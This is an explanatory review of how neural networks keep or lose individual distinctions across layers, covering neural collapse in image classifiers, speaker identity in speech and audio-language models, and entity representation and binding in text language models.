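In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens when training continues after a classifier already labels every training image correctly. The images of each class gather ever more tightly around one point, a tendency known as neural collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) defines it by three conditions, for training sets with equally many images per class:

- Every training image has the same last-layer vector as the others in its class, namely the class mean.
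- Seen from the centre of all the class means, each mean is equally far away, and the angle between any two of them is the same.
- The classifier's weights for each class point in the same direction as the class mean.

Under these conditions, the network simply assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean.

Complete collapse is an ideal, and researchers measure how close a layer comes to it by comparing the spread within classes with the spread between them. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, use a simple version:

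$$R = \frac{\text{average of } \|h_i - \mu_{c(i)}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\mu_c - \mu\|^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the mean of its class, and $\mu$ is the mean of all images. The top line is the within-class variance and the bottom line is the between-class variance. $R$ is 0 if every image's vector equals its class mean.

Suppose a tiny network processes two photographs of cars and two of boats and gives each one a vector of two numbers. The first number reflects the class and the second reflects the light, with one sunny and one cloudy photograph in each class:

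| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (10, 1) and (10, −1) |
| Boats | (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) | (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) |
| Class means | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (10, 0) and (−10, 0) |
| Within-class variance | 9 | 1 |
| Between-class variance | 1 | 100 |
| $R$ | 9 | 0.01 |

In the early layer, each photograph lies 3 units from its class mean, and each class mean lies 1 unit from the centre, so $R = 3^2/1^2 = 9$. The sunny car's nearest neighbour is the sunny boat, 2 units away, while the other car is 6 units away. In the late layer, the other car is 2 units from the sunny car, and the nearest boat is 20 units away.

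The ratio can fall without any loss of detail. If the late vectors were (30, 3) and (30, −3) for the cars and (−30, 3) and (−30, −3) for the boats, $R$ would again be 0.01, but the two cars would be as far apart as in the early layer. The same effect can make two cars in one photograph look alike by cosine similarity.

Many papers use another measure, $\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse (an inverse that leaves out directions with no variation). It includes differences within a class only along directions in which the class means also differ. In the example, the class means differ in the first number and photographs of the same class differ in the second, so this measure is 0 at both layers. A value of 0 would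 indicate complete collapse, even though in the early layer every photograph's nearest neighbour belongs to the wrong class. Real networks rarely separate the two kinds of variation this completely, but a low value is still only weak evidence that a network has merged the individual images.

Collapse builds up over several layers. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites studies that observed it in intermediate layers as well as the last one, and Gawade and colleagues derived a formula for how it progresses in a simplified case. They considered deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, and assumed that the inputs treat all classes, and all images within a class, symmetrically. In their theory, each layer then multiplies the ratio by the same factor $q$, which is less than 1:

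$$R_\ell = R_0\, q^{\ell}$$

The factor is closer to 1 in wider networks, so they collapse more slowly with depth. Linear networks trained on four invented classes followed the formula after a slower start. In a small network with activation functions, the ratio also fell from layer to layer, and in the deeper layers it fell more than the theory predicted.

A steady fall in the ratio $R$ could still look sudden in a list of neighbours. In the example, a car's nearest neighbour is a boat whenever $R$ is above 1 and the other car whenever $R$ is below 1. If $R$ started at 9 and each layer multiplied it by 0.6, it would be 1.17 after four layers and 0.70 after five. The neighbours would stay the same for four layers and then all switch at the fifth. This may help explain why linear probes improve steadily in ResNet-152 while the neighbour lists change abruptly, although nobody has tested this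 explanation on that network.

The structure that survives a collapse depends on the training target. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* reports that when a network learns to predict a continuous quantity, its collapsed vectors preserve the variation in that quantity. A network trained to predict age in years would then keep a 30-year-old closer to a 31-year-old than to a 70-year-old, whereas a network trained to predict age brackets would, after complete collapse, place all brackets equally far apart. By the same logic, a network trained to identify individual people would gather each person's examples around a separate point, which can be studied in speech models.

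### Why collapse is usually incomplete

*Neural Collapse by Design* notes that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice. The tree of classes in ResNet-152 also suggests that collapse is incomplete, because under complete collapse all class means would be equally far apart, and one breed of dog would be no closer to another than to a ship.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether a network keeps distinctions that its labels leave out. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five unnatural pairs, such as cats with ships and aeroplanes with dogs. A ResNet-18 trained on these five labels reached perfect training accuracy, and its last-layer vectors formed five tight groups, as neural collapse predicts. But the two original classes within each group still formed separate clusters, even after 1,000 passes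 through the data.

They then tried to recover the ten classes from the network's vectors. For each merged class, they reduced the vectors to two dimensions and used an algorithm to divide them into two clusters. They trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten clusters, and it correctly classified over 93% of new images, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The researchers supplied the number of original classes and chose the best match between clusters and class names, but the network had never received a label that distinguished a cat from a ship.

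The timing shows that part of the structure comes from the images themselves. The vectors formed ten clusters early in training, and these drew together into five only later. In another test, Yang and colleagues randomly split each original class into two labels. The vectors again formed ten clusters before separating according to the 20 labels, and traces of the ten classes remained at the end.

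This evidence concerns kinds of object rather than individual photographs. A cat and a ship have little in common, so keeping them apart is much easier than keeping two red cars apart. The evidence is weaker for kinds that resemble each other. On natural groups of classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the network mixed crabs with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles, though it still separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses and trains. The effect also depended on the architecture, since another network, VGG, did not show it on the merged CIFAR-10 classes.

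Harder datasets also leave more spread within each class. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, divide the typical distance of an image from its class mean by the length of that mean. The result was about 0.00075 for MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, and 0.33 for ImageNet. If the deviations of two images are unrelated, a value of 0.33 gives them a cosine similarity of roughly

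$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.33^2} \approx 0.90$$

Two ImageNet photographs of the same class have similar but far from identical representations in the last layer. On MNIST, the corresponding similarity differs from 1 by less than one part in a million.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet's many more classes and the greater variation among photographs within each class. Developers also usually stop training before the late phase in which collapse becomes strong, and they randomly crop and alter the training images, which adds variation. The spread tends to be larger in classes that a network often gets wrong. Some of the remaining variation may therefore reflect the network's uncertainty about the class, so a large spread is not in itself evidence of useful information about each photograph.

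Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, found that one kind of variation grew as collapse progressed. They trained simple networks with six hidden layers and treated the units of each layer as a graph. The strength of the link between two units was the correlation of their activations across the images of one class. For each class, they split the images into two random halves, built a graph from each half, and compared the strengths of the links that held each graph together. During training on CIFAR-10, the usual measure of collapse in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 to 0.034, while the difference between the two halves grew to about 60 times its initial value.

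Part of this increase came from units that stopped responding to some classes. After the researchers excluded most such units, the difference still rose to 47 times its initial value. But correlation ignores the size of the activations, so it can detect patterns in variation too small to matter to the network. Each graph also describes a whole group of images, and if two random halves of a class give very different graphs, the remaining variation might be mostly noise. The finding shows that collapsed vectors still differ in some respects, but it gives little reason to think that the network keeps individual photographs distinct.

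### What a single vector leaves out

All these studies represent an image, or a piece of it, by one vector. How much that vector leaves out depends on how the network combines patches. Huang and colleagues measured this loss for the summary token of DINOv2-Large, using pictures of 18 coloured shapes. Describing one of these pictures correctly requires knowing its colours, its shapes, and which colour goes with which shape. They call this last part binding information.

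They write the contents of a picture as a list $O$ of 64 yes-or-no entries, one for each combination of eight colours and eight shapes. If $Z$ is the network's representation of the picture, the binding information in $Z$ is

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the list, in bits, before looking at the representation, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a picture contains either a red square and a blue circle or a red circle and a blue square, with equal probability, so $H(O)$ is 1 bit. A representation that records only "red, blue, square, circle" fits both pictures, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the binding information is 0. If the representation also links red with square, no uncertainty remains and the binding information is 1 bit.

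Huang and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty by training probes to predict the list. A probe's average loss, in bits, can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so the method gives a minimum for the binding information. The figures given earlier, 48.5% for the summary token and 92.2% for all the final patch tokens, come from this method.

About 33 of the list's 39.9 bits remain after removing those that only concern which colours and shapes are present. The summary token held 42.4% of these remaining bits, and the patches held 94.1%. A linear probe recovered less than 1% of them from the summary token, while a quadratic probe recovered 37.9%. The summary token therefore seems to store pairings mostly as products of colour and shape features, which a linear probe cannot recover.

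The patches do much better than the summary token partly because each object has its own patches. For each possible combination, such as "red square", the patch probe learned a query that weighted every patch, then read the weighted average. When the object was in the picture, the highest weight almost always fell on one of its patches. This probe could concentrate on one object at a time, whereas the summary token has to combine all 18 objects in one vector before any of them is probed.

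Simple averaging shows how such a step can destroy the pairings. Suppose each object's vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Two different pictures then have the same total:

$$(\text{red} + \text{square}) + (\text{blue} + \text{circle}) = (\text{red} + \text{circle}) + (\text{blue} + \text{square})$$

No probe could tell the pictures apart using only the average of the object vectors, although the separate vectors distinguish them perfectly. In this case, the pairing of colour and shape survives through the layers until pooling removes it. If each object's vector also contained a feature for "red and square together", the pairing would survive the average. DINOv2's summary token is not a plain average, and it retains almost half of the binding information, probably because it contains products of colour and shape features.

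The gap between 48.5% and 92.2% is uncertain because the figures come from different kinds of probe and each is a minimum, so a better probe might recover more from the summary token. The pictures are also unusually crowded. An ordinary photograph has fewer objects, but they can hide one another, which makes binding harder. In computer-generated scenes of simple solids, a vector that joined the summary token to the average of the patches held 58.7% of the binding information beyond colours and shapes when the camera looked down from above, and 45.0% when the camera was low and objects hid each other more.

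Pooling can change which network looks better. When Li and colleagues tested pairs of patches, DINOv2-Large identified parts of one object more accurately than CLIP. With the summary token joined to the average patch, CLIP did better in three of Huang and colleagues' four tests, while DINOv2-Large did better on one set of ordinary photographs. On pictures with seven colours and seven shapes, CLIP held 47.7% of the binding information beyond the features themselves, compared with 41.8% for DINOv2-Large and 56.4% for a version of CLIP that takes larger images. The tasks differ in more than pooling, since one tests which patches belong together and the other tests which colour goes with which shape. But CLIP's training compares each caption with a single vector for the whole image, which may lead it to encode phrases such as "red square" in that vector.

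## Speech models: when the speaker's identity fades and when it is kept

The speaker and the words can vary independently in speech, since two people can say the same word and one person can say many. Researchers can therefore check at each layer whether a network still tells speakers apart when the words give no clue. In this work, an instance is one person, heard in several recordings. Later layers could instead group speech by category, either the speech sound (such as every "ah", no matter who says it) or the type of speaker (such as women or children).

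Much of the evidence comes from four networks that learn from unlabelled speech: wav2vec 2.0 (wav2vec2 for short), HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec. Each turns a recording into a series of vectors, one for every 20-millisecond frame, and passes them through a stack of transformer layers, usually 12 or 24. During training, the network predicts something about hidden stretches of the recording.

### Probes for voices and speech sounds

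Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, trained two linear probes on single-frame vectors from each layer. The recordings came from 40 people reading audiobooks, with at least eight minutes from each. The first probe predicted which of the 40 people was speaking. The researchers trained it on a random half of each person's recordings and tested it on the other half. The second probe predicted which of 39 speech sounds the frame belonged to. Software had labeled the frames by aligning the transcripts with the audio. The researchers trained this probe on half of the speakers and tested it on the other half, so it could not rely on familiar voices.

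A speaker probe cannot be tested on new people, because it has no label for them. A high score shows that a layer separates a fixed set of known voices, which is easier than judging whether two unfamiliar recordings come from one person.

Many other studies average all the frames of a recording before they apply the probe. Suppose each frame's vector is the sum of a constant voice part and a changing sound part. Averaging leaves the voice part unchanged, while the sound parts largely cancel. If the $n$ frames were independent, averaging would shrink the sound part by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, or 17 for a six-second recording of 300 frames. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real factor is smaller. An averaged vector can therefore identify a speaker even when single frames do so poorly.

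### Where speaker identity peaks and fades

*Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (Elbanna, 2023) found that 100 speakers were identified most accurately from layer 4 of 24 in wav2vec2, layer 7 of 48 in HuBERT and layer 3 of 24 in data2vec. All three layers are 13% to 17% of the way through their networks, and accuracy fell in later layers. On a larger set of speakers, the best HuBERT layer reached 89.7% accuracy, while the final layers of wav2vec2 and data2vec did worse than acoustic features such as spectrograms.

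Mohamed and colleagues found an even lower score for these two networks. In the networks' later layers, the speaker probe did worse than on an untrained network. Scores in the untrained network rose with depth, perhaps because each layer mixes in more of the recording, which acts a little like averaging. Speaker accuracy varied far more between networks than speech-sound accuracy did.

More recent measurements also put the peak early. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, averaged each recording and trained probes on 20 Mandarin speakers. They included Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on transcribed recordings:

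| Network | Best layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 99.8% (layer 1) | 94.8% (layer 12) |
| HuBERT | 99.5% (layer 5) | 95.3% (layer 12) |
| wav2vec2 | 99.3% (layer 1) | 95.0% (layer 12) |
| Whisper | 97.5% (layer 3) | 92.0% (layer 6) |

These drops are small partly because the test is easy. With 98 speakers, WavLM's accuracy fell from about 97% in its first layers to about 76% in its last four. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the 32 main directions of variation, accuracy fell from 95.8% at the input to the first layer to 62.7% at the last layer. A probe can still decode the speaker from WavLM's late layers, but less of the speaker information lies along the directions that dominate similarity.

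### Separate directions for voice and sound

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied how one vector holds both kinds of information in older recurrent networks that learn by predicting upcoming audio. They averaged the frame vectors for each of 40 speakers and found the directions in which these averages differ most, then did the same for the 39 speech sounds. In the largest network, they compared each of the top 20 speaker directions with its closest speech-sound direction. The average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was 0.13, so the two sets of directions were nearly at right angles (orthogonal).

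If $v$ is a speaker direction of length 1, this formula removes it from a vector $z$:

$$z' = z - (z^\top v)\,v$$

Suppose the first number in a vector depends only on the speaker and the second only on the sound. Anna's "ah" is (2, 5) and Ben's is (−2, 5). With the speaker direction $v = (1, 0)$, the formula turns both into (0, 5), which removes the difference between the speakers and keeps the sound intact. If the speaker direction were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the formula would turn Anna's vector into (−1.12, 0.84) and also remove most of the sound.

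When Liu and colleagues removed all 40 speaker directions from the 512-dimensional vectors, the speaker probe's error rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while the speech-sound probe's error rose only from 25.18% to 25.37%. Some speaker information remained, since guessing among 40 people would be wrong 97.5% of the time. Removing 57 directions computed from 251 other people also worked, though less completely, with a speaker error of 65.52%. The network therefore seems to represent voices along shared directions instead of having a separate marker for each person.

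A similarity of 0.13 means little by itself, because random directions in 512 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. Mohamed and colleagues' comparison with untrained networks is more informative. In an untrained version of the same network, the leading speaker and speech-sound directions were strongly aligned. All six trained networks in their study, including the four transformers described above, kept speaker and speech-sound information more separate than the untrained ones did. Storing them separately leaves little need to discard speaker identity in order to represent speech sounds, so its fading must have another explanation.

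### Networks trained to recognise speakers

The training task may explain which distinctions a network keeps. The network would keep those that help with its task and gradually lose the others, and depth would only provide the layers in which this happens. The image results loosely fit this idea. Category faded near the output of the network that predicts the next pixel, and MAE, which fills in missing pixels, did poorly on the same-object probe. Speech allows a stronger test because researchers can train one network to ignore the speaker and another to ignore the words.

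Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, compared general speech networks with two that specialise in voices. One of the specialists learned to name 5,994 speakers. The other used the DINO method, with segments of one recording in place of crops of one image. The words change from segment to segment but the voice does not, so this task rewards a description of the voice. The researchers tested each network with probes that could draw on all its layers:

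| Network | Speaker accuracy | Speech-sound error | Accuracy on spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 92.9% | 4.3% | 98.7% |
| DINO speaker network | 97.6% | 33.8% | 88.5% |
| Supervised speaker network | 98.5% | 34.1% | 84.1% |
| Plain acoustic features | 0.1% | 96.9% | 4.5% |

The order of layers was also reversed. In WavLM Large, speaker probes relied mainly on the first half of the network and speech-sound probes on later layers. In the speaker networks, speech-sound probes relied most on the first block. Ashihara and colleagues conclude that speaker networks tend to disregard linguistic information, but the table supports a milder claim, since these networks still did far better than plain acoustic features on speech sounds and commands. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the training task, because WavLM Large has about 20 times as many parameters, a different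 architecture and different training data.

Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, removed most of these differences. They fine-tuned one copy of each pretrained network to transcribe speech and another to identify speakers, then probed every layer for the speaker's group. Ordinary probes did badly on new speakers because they had memorised individuals. A probe for age, for example, can score well in training by matching each voice to that speaker's age. To prevent this, Herron and colleagues compressed each vector to five numbers and trained the compression to keep information about the group and discard information about the individual.

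After the network was trained to transcribe speech, gender and age became much harder to detect in its later layers, while dialect and native-speaker status stayed detectable. When it was trained to identify speakers instead, those layers kept gender, age and individual identity. Herron and colleagues suggest that dialect survives transcription training because it affects which sounds a speaker uses for a written word, whereas vocal pitch doesn't help to work out the spelling. Both versions had the same starting network and depth, so this comparison is the best evidence that the task can determine which distinctions fade.

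### Testing the argument on similar tasks

If the task decides what fades, networks with similar tasks should have similar layer profiles. HuBERT and wav2vec2 both predict hidden stretches of speech, yet they differ in what their last layers hold. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, looked for the cause. Both networks minimise a loss of the same form:

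$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(x, e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\text{sim}(x, e_{c'})/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the output for a hidden frame, $e_c$ is the vector of the correct label, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. In HuBERT, the set $C$ contains every possible label. In wav2vec2, it contains the correct label and a sample of wrong ones from other frames of the same recording. The wrong labels therefore come from the same speaker as the correct one, so information about the voice doesn't help to tell them apart. This plausibly explains why wav2vec2 loses that information.

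The networks also get their labels in different ways. wav2vec2 learns its labels as it trains, whereas HuBERT trains in rounds. In the first round, the labels are 100 clusters of simple acoustic features. For the second round, the researchers cluster the vectors from a middle layer of the first network into 500 groups and train a new network from scratch to predict those groups.

Huo and Dunbar trained networks with both kinds of loss for two rounds each. To measure speaker identity, they averaged a layer's output over each recording and computed the correlation between weighted sums of the layer's dimensions and speaker labels. The training round affected the results much more than the loss, which made little difference. In first-round networks, the correlation with speaker identity was highest in the final layers, while in second-round networks it dropped there, and a third round lowered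 it further. The correlation with words rose with each round. A wav2vec2 network trained for as many steps as two rounds combined still resembled the first-round networks, so longer training does not explain these changes.

So what the network has to predict matters more than the formula that scores its predictions. Huo and Dunbar suggest that each round of training produces more abstract labels, which favour whatever the previous network had already emphasised. They add that every training recording contains only one speaker, so the network never has to compare two voices. Two other studies support the role of the labels, though neither measured speaker identity. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) found that second-round labels moved speech-sound information to higher layers even when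 the amount of training was the same. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a probability for each of 100 clusters. Shuffling the smaller probabilities among the clusters lowered speech-sound accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 points.

The results for wav2vec2 conflict. Huo and Dunbar found that its late layers correlated well with speaker identity, but Mohamed and colleagues identified speakers less accurately from those layers than from an untrained network. Averaging could explain part of the difference, since Huo and Dunbar averaged over frames and Mohamed and colleagues used single frames. But Elbanna also pooled the frames of each recording and still found that the final layer did poorly. *InsideSSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) reports that the vectors of wav2vec2's smaller version collapse onto few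 dimensions around layer 11 of 12, which might affect a classifier and a correlation differently. Public versions of wav2vec2 also differ, and some have had extra training in transcription. Until someone measures both correlation and classification accuracy on the same version, results from its late layers are weak evidence for any account of why speaker identity fades.

Networks trained directly to transcribe speech also differ in the depth at which speaker traits are easiest to decode, so the broad task doesn't determine that depth. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026) compared 12 Whisper models with five other transformer recognisers. Gender was easiest to decode at an average relative depth of 0.338 in Whisper and 0.149 in the others. For accent, the averages were 0.669 and 0.342.

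Whisper also keeps some information that a transcript doesn't seem to need, such as speaking style. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) measured how well a probe could identify seven speaking styles in Whisper-large-v2. Accuracy rose from about 51% at the first layer to about 83% at the last, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Over the same layers, a measure of overall similarity between the styles stayed at 0.92 or higher, where 1 means identical geometry. Speaking style can therefore be decoded from Whisper's late layers, but it doesn't dominate their geometry.

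### Voices in current language models

Many language models now take speech as input. Most of them first pass the audio through a separate speech network such as Whisper's encoder, so the language model never receives the raw signal. Google's Gemma-4-12B has no such encoder, and its 48 layers do all the processing. Rahul, Shruthi B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, probed each layer on 4,620 recordings of people reading sentences:

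| Property | Best layer | Layer 24 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker (accuracy) | 99.7% (layer 6) | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Gender (F1) | 0.998 (layer 8) | at least 0.948 | 0.998 |
| Speech sound (F1) | 0.646 (layer 11) | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Pitch (share of variation explained) | 0.93 (layer 4) | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The probes for speaker and gender take the average of a recording's vectors as input.

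This is the clearest example in speech of a network that loses the individual and keeps the category. The final speaker score is even close to what gender alone would give. The recordings come from 462 people, so guessing is right 1/462, or 0.2%, of the time. Someone who knew only the speaker's gender and guessed within that group would be right 2/462, or 0.4%, of the time. (The difference amounts to about ten recordings, so the match could be luck.)

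The contrast is partly due to the test. The speaker probe had about eight training recordings per person, while the gender probe had over a thousand for each gender, so a weak gender signal would be much easier to find. A nonlinear probe might also recover more information. Speech sounds faded in Gemma's late layers as well, so those layers did not simply replace the speaker's identity with speech content. Rahul and colleagues read only the vectors at the audio positions and gave the model no question to answer, so the results don't show what it would pass on if a user asked who was speaking.

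Gender is not always kept. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, which both use a separate audio encoder. Probes for age, gender and emotion did well in the first seven of 28 language-model layers, then declined to near chance. *AudioLens* (2025) found that gender information was concentrated in the middle-to-late layers of two earlier Qwen models. But it examined the last token before the models answered a question, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged the audio tokens. A distinction can fade at the audio positions after attention has copied it to the position where the model uses it.

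Yang and colleagues also compared how a user's voice and words affect a model's vectors. When a synthetic speaker said "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old" before the same question, the vectors for the two versions moved apart from layer 7 onwards. When a child's voice and an adult's voice asked the question without stating an age, the vectors became more alike over the same layers. Age therefore affected the models' vectors when it was stated, but had little effect when only the voice conveyed it.

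This affected the answers. Yang and colleagues wrote 70 questions about tasks that are safe for adults but risky for a child alone, such as fixing a broken lamp, and asked them in synthetic children's voices. GPT-4.1 judged that only 7.14% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers and 4.29% of Kimi-Audio's took the child's age into account. After the researchers fine-tuned the first 15 layers on other questions whose best answer depends on the speaker's age, gender or emotion, the rates rose to 97.14% and 98.57%. A change in training was enough to make the models use the distinction, so the architecture was evidently no obstacle. However, what Kimi-Audio learned depended partly on the training voices. On questions where the speaker's gender matters, its share of suitable answers fell from 96.5% to 68.5% when the researchers switched to new speakers from another speech generator.

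Recognising one particular person by voice is harder than recognising a category of user, such as children. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, found that audio-language models had limited ability to tell whether two recordings came from the same speaker without extra training. Light fine-tuning improved them substantially, but they still performed worse than dedicated speaker-recognition systems. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-SP*, first trained Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder on speaker labels and then trained the language model to compare voices. The error rate was 4.37%, compared with 7.01% for a simpler way of adapting the same model, measured at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common.

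## How language models keep people and things in a text apart

If text models followed the pattern of the car scene, their early layers would group mentions of people and things by spelling, their middle layers by individual, and their late layers by kind, such as politicians or rugby teams.

### Grouping mentions by entity

Sakata and colleagues looked for grouping by individual in five language models, using about 160,000 sentences that mention 7,877 known entities. They represented each mention by the vector of its last token. A language model reads from left to right, so at the word "Georgia" it may not have reached the words that show which Georgia the writer means. To get round this, they entered every sentence twice and used the second mention. At each layer, they then took these steps:

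1. Average the vectors of all mentions of an entity to find its centre.
2. Assign every mention to the nearest centre, which creates one cluster per entity.
3. Calculate each cluster's purity, the share of its mentions that belong to its most common entity.
4. Calculate each entity's inverse purity, the share of its mentions that landed in its own cluster.
5. Combine the averages of the two into an F1 score.

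Suppose the data contain 10 mentions of Barack Obama. Eight land in his cluster, along with four mentions of Michelle Obama. The purity is 8/12, or 0.67, and the inverse purity is 8/10, or 0.80. Together they give

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

One version of the test used ambiguous names, such as "Oxford", which can refer to a city, a university or a town in Mississippi. Another used entities whose names differ in spelling. The table gives F1 scores averaged over levels of difficulty for Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers. FastText is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context:

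| Layer | Keeping namesakes apart | Grouping different names for one entity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any attention) | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Random vectors | 0.67 | 0.00 |

At layer 0, every "Georgia" has the same vector. Attention then brings in information from the rest of the sentence, and most of the improvement in telling namesakes apart comes in the first layer. Linking two different names that belong to one team takes a few more layers. Over the whole dataset, scores peaked at a relative depth of about 0.2.

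After that, namesakes stay separate right up to the output, but the models get worse at grouping different names for one entity. By the end, Llama-2 7B does this hardly better than FastText, and the other three large models show the same decline. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with identifying the entity. This decline doesn't match the change expected from the car scene, because merging individuals into kinds would lower the score for namesakes.

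Even random vectors scored 0.67 in that column, however, because an ambiguous name has only a few possible referents. The gap between 0.67 and 0.88 is real but much smaller than the gap between 0.35 and 0.88.

### Why 20 dimensions

The results for random vectors also show why Sakata and colleagues reduced everything to 20 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, random vectors reached an F1 of 0.99 on the full dataset. Each mention contributes to its own entity's centre, and random vectors with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so even a small contribution is enough to make that centre the nearest. With 20 dimensions, the random score fell to 0.01, while Llama-2 7B still scored 0.91 and never exceeded 0.96 with more dimensions.

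The 20 dimensions come from linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The result therefore shows that a few directions are enough to tell thousands of entities apart, but not that the other dimensions lack this information or that identity governs overall similarity. FastText vectors also scored 0.85 after the same reduction, since most names in the full dataset are easy to recognise from spelling. The random vectors did not go through this label-based step, so they can't be used to measure how much separation it creates by itself.

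Sakata and colleagues also tested whether a model can use these vectors to tell similar entities apart. They took a mention's vector from one layer of Llama-2 13B and inserted it into a question about which of two similar entities, such as San Diego and San Francisco, the mention referred to. With vectors from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was slightly more accurate for entities with better-separated vectors (a correlation of 0.18), so separation explains little of the model's success.

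### Building an entity over many layers

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, conclude that a model builds its representation of an entity gradually, with many attention and feed-forward blocks contributing. They switched off one block at a time and measured how much the vector at the end of a name changed. Outside the first layer, no single block made a noticeable difference. They found no layer where the model finishes identifying an entity and then passes the result on, although an early peak might suggest one.

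They measured change by cosine similarity, which can miss a small difference that matters. Switching off one block also won't reveal its role if another block can do the same work. But the finding is compatible with the table for Llama-2 7B, where the first layer contributes the most on namesakes and later layers add a little at a time.

In their main experiment, Morand and colleagues had language models write out a full name from the vector of its last token. They fed this vector back in at the bottom of the network, along with a second vector trained to act as an instruction. Vectors from middle layers worked best, and the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. When one of these models, Phi-2, was also given the original sentence, it reached 93%. The last token's vector therefore often lacks the full name, and the model copies the rest from the text. As a control, they trained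 new instruction vectors for random three-token sequences, and Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these sequences without context and 19% with it.

The peak is deeper here than in Sakata and colleagues' test, probably because the tasks differ. A vector can differ from those of other entities without holding enough information to spell out a name.

The mistakes are informative too. Phi-2 turned the footballer Roberto Mancini into Carlo Mazzone, another figure in Italian football, and Kim Pan Keun into Lee Dong-kook, another Korean name. In such cases the vector seems to have kept the kind of person and lost the individual. This happened more with names that are rare in training data, so a text model may fall back on category for people it knows little about. (Some "mistakes" were harmless, such as writing "Yangon" for "Rangoon", the same city.)

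### How a model ties a person to a city

A language model recognises famous names using knowledge from training. It has no such knowledge of most people in a conversation, so it has to learn from the text which facts belong to whom. In the sentence "Alice lives in Shanghai, Bob lives in Paris," the model has to bind each person to the right city, just as an image network has to bind each colour to the right shape.

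Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve it with tags, which they call binding IDs. In the example, it would work like this:

1. The model adds a vector meaning roughly "pair 1" to the vector for Alice.
2. It adds a matching "pair 1" vector to the vector for Shanghai.
3. It adds "pair 2" vectors to Bob and Paris.
4. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the city whose tag matches Bob's and finds Paris.

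For an attribute $a$, such as a city, in pair $k$, the vector is a sum:

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_A(a)$ represents the city and $b_A(k)$ is the tag. The formula for people is similar but uses separate tags. Li and colleagues later made the same assumption about image patches when they split each vector into a feature part and a binding part.

To test the account, Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30B texts that paired two people with two countries. They averaged over many texts to estimate the difference between the "pair 2" and "pair 1" tags. By adding this difference to one vector and subtracting it from the other, they could swap the tags and leave the names and countries alone. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer:

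| Change | Question about person 1 | Question about person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both sets of tags | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Make both changes with random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

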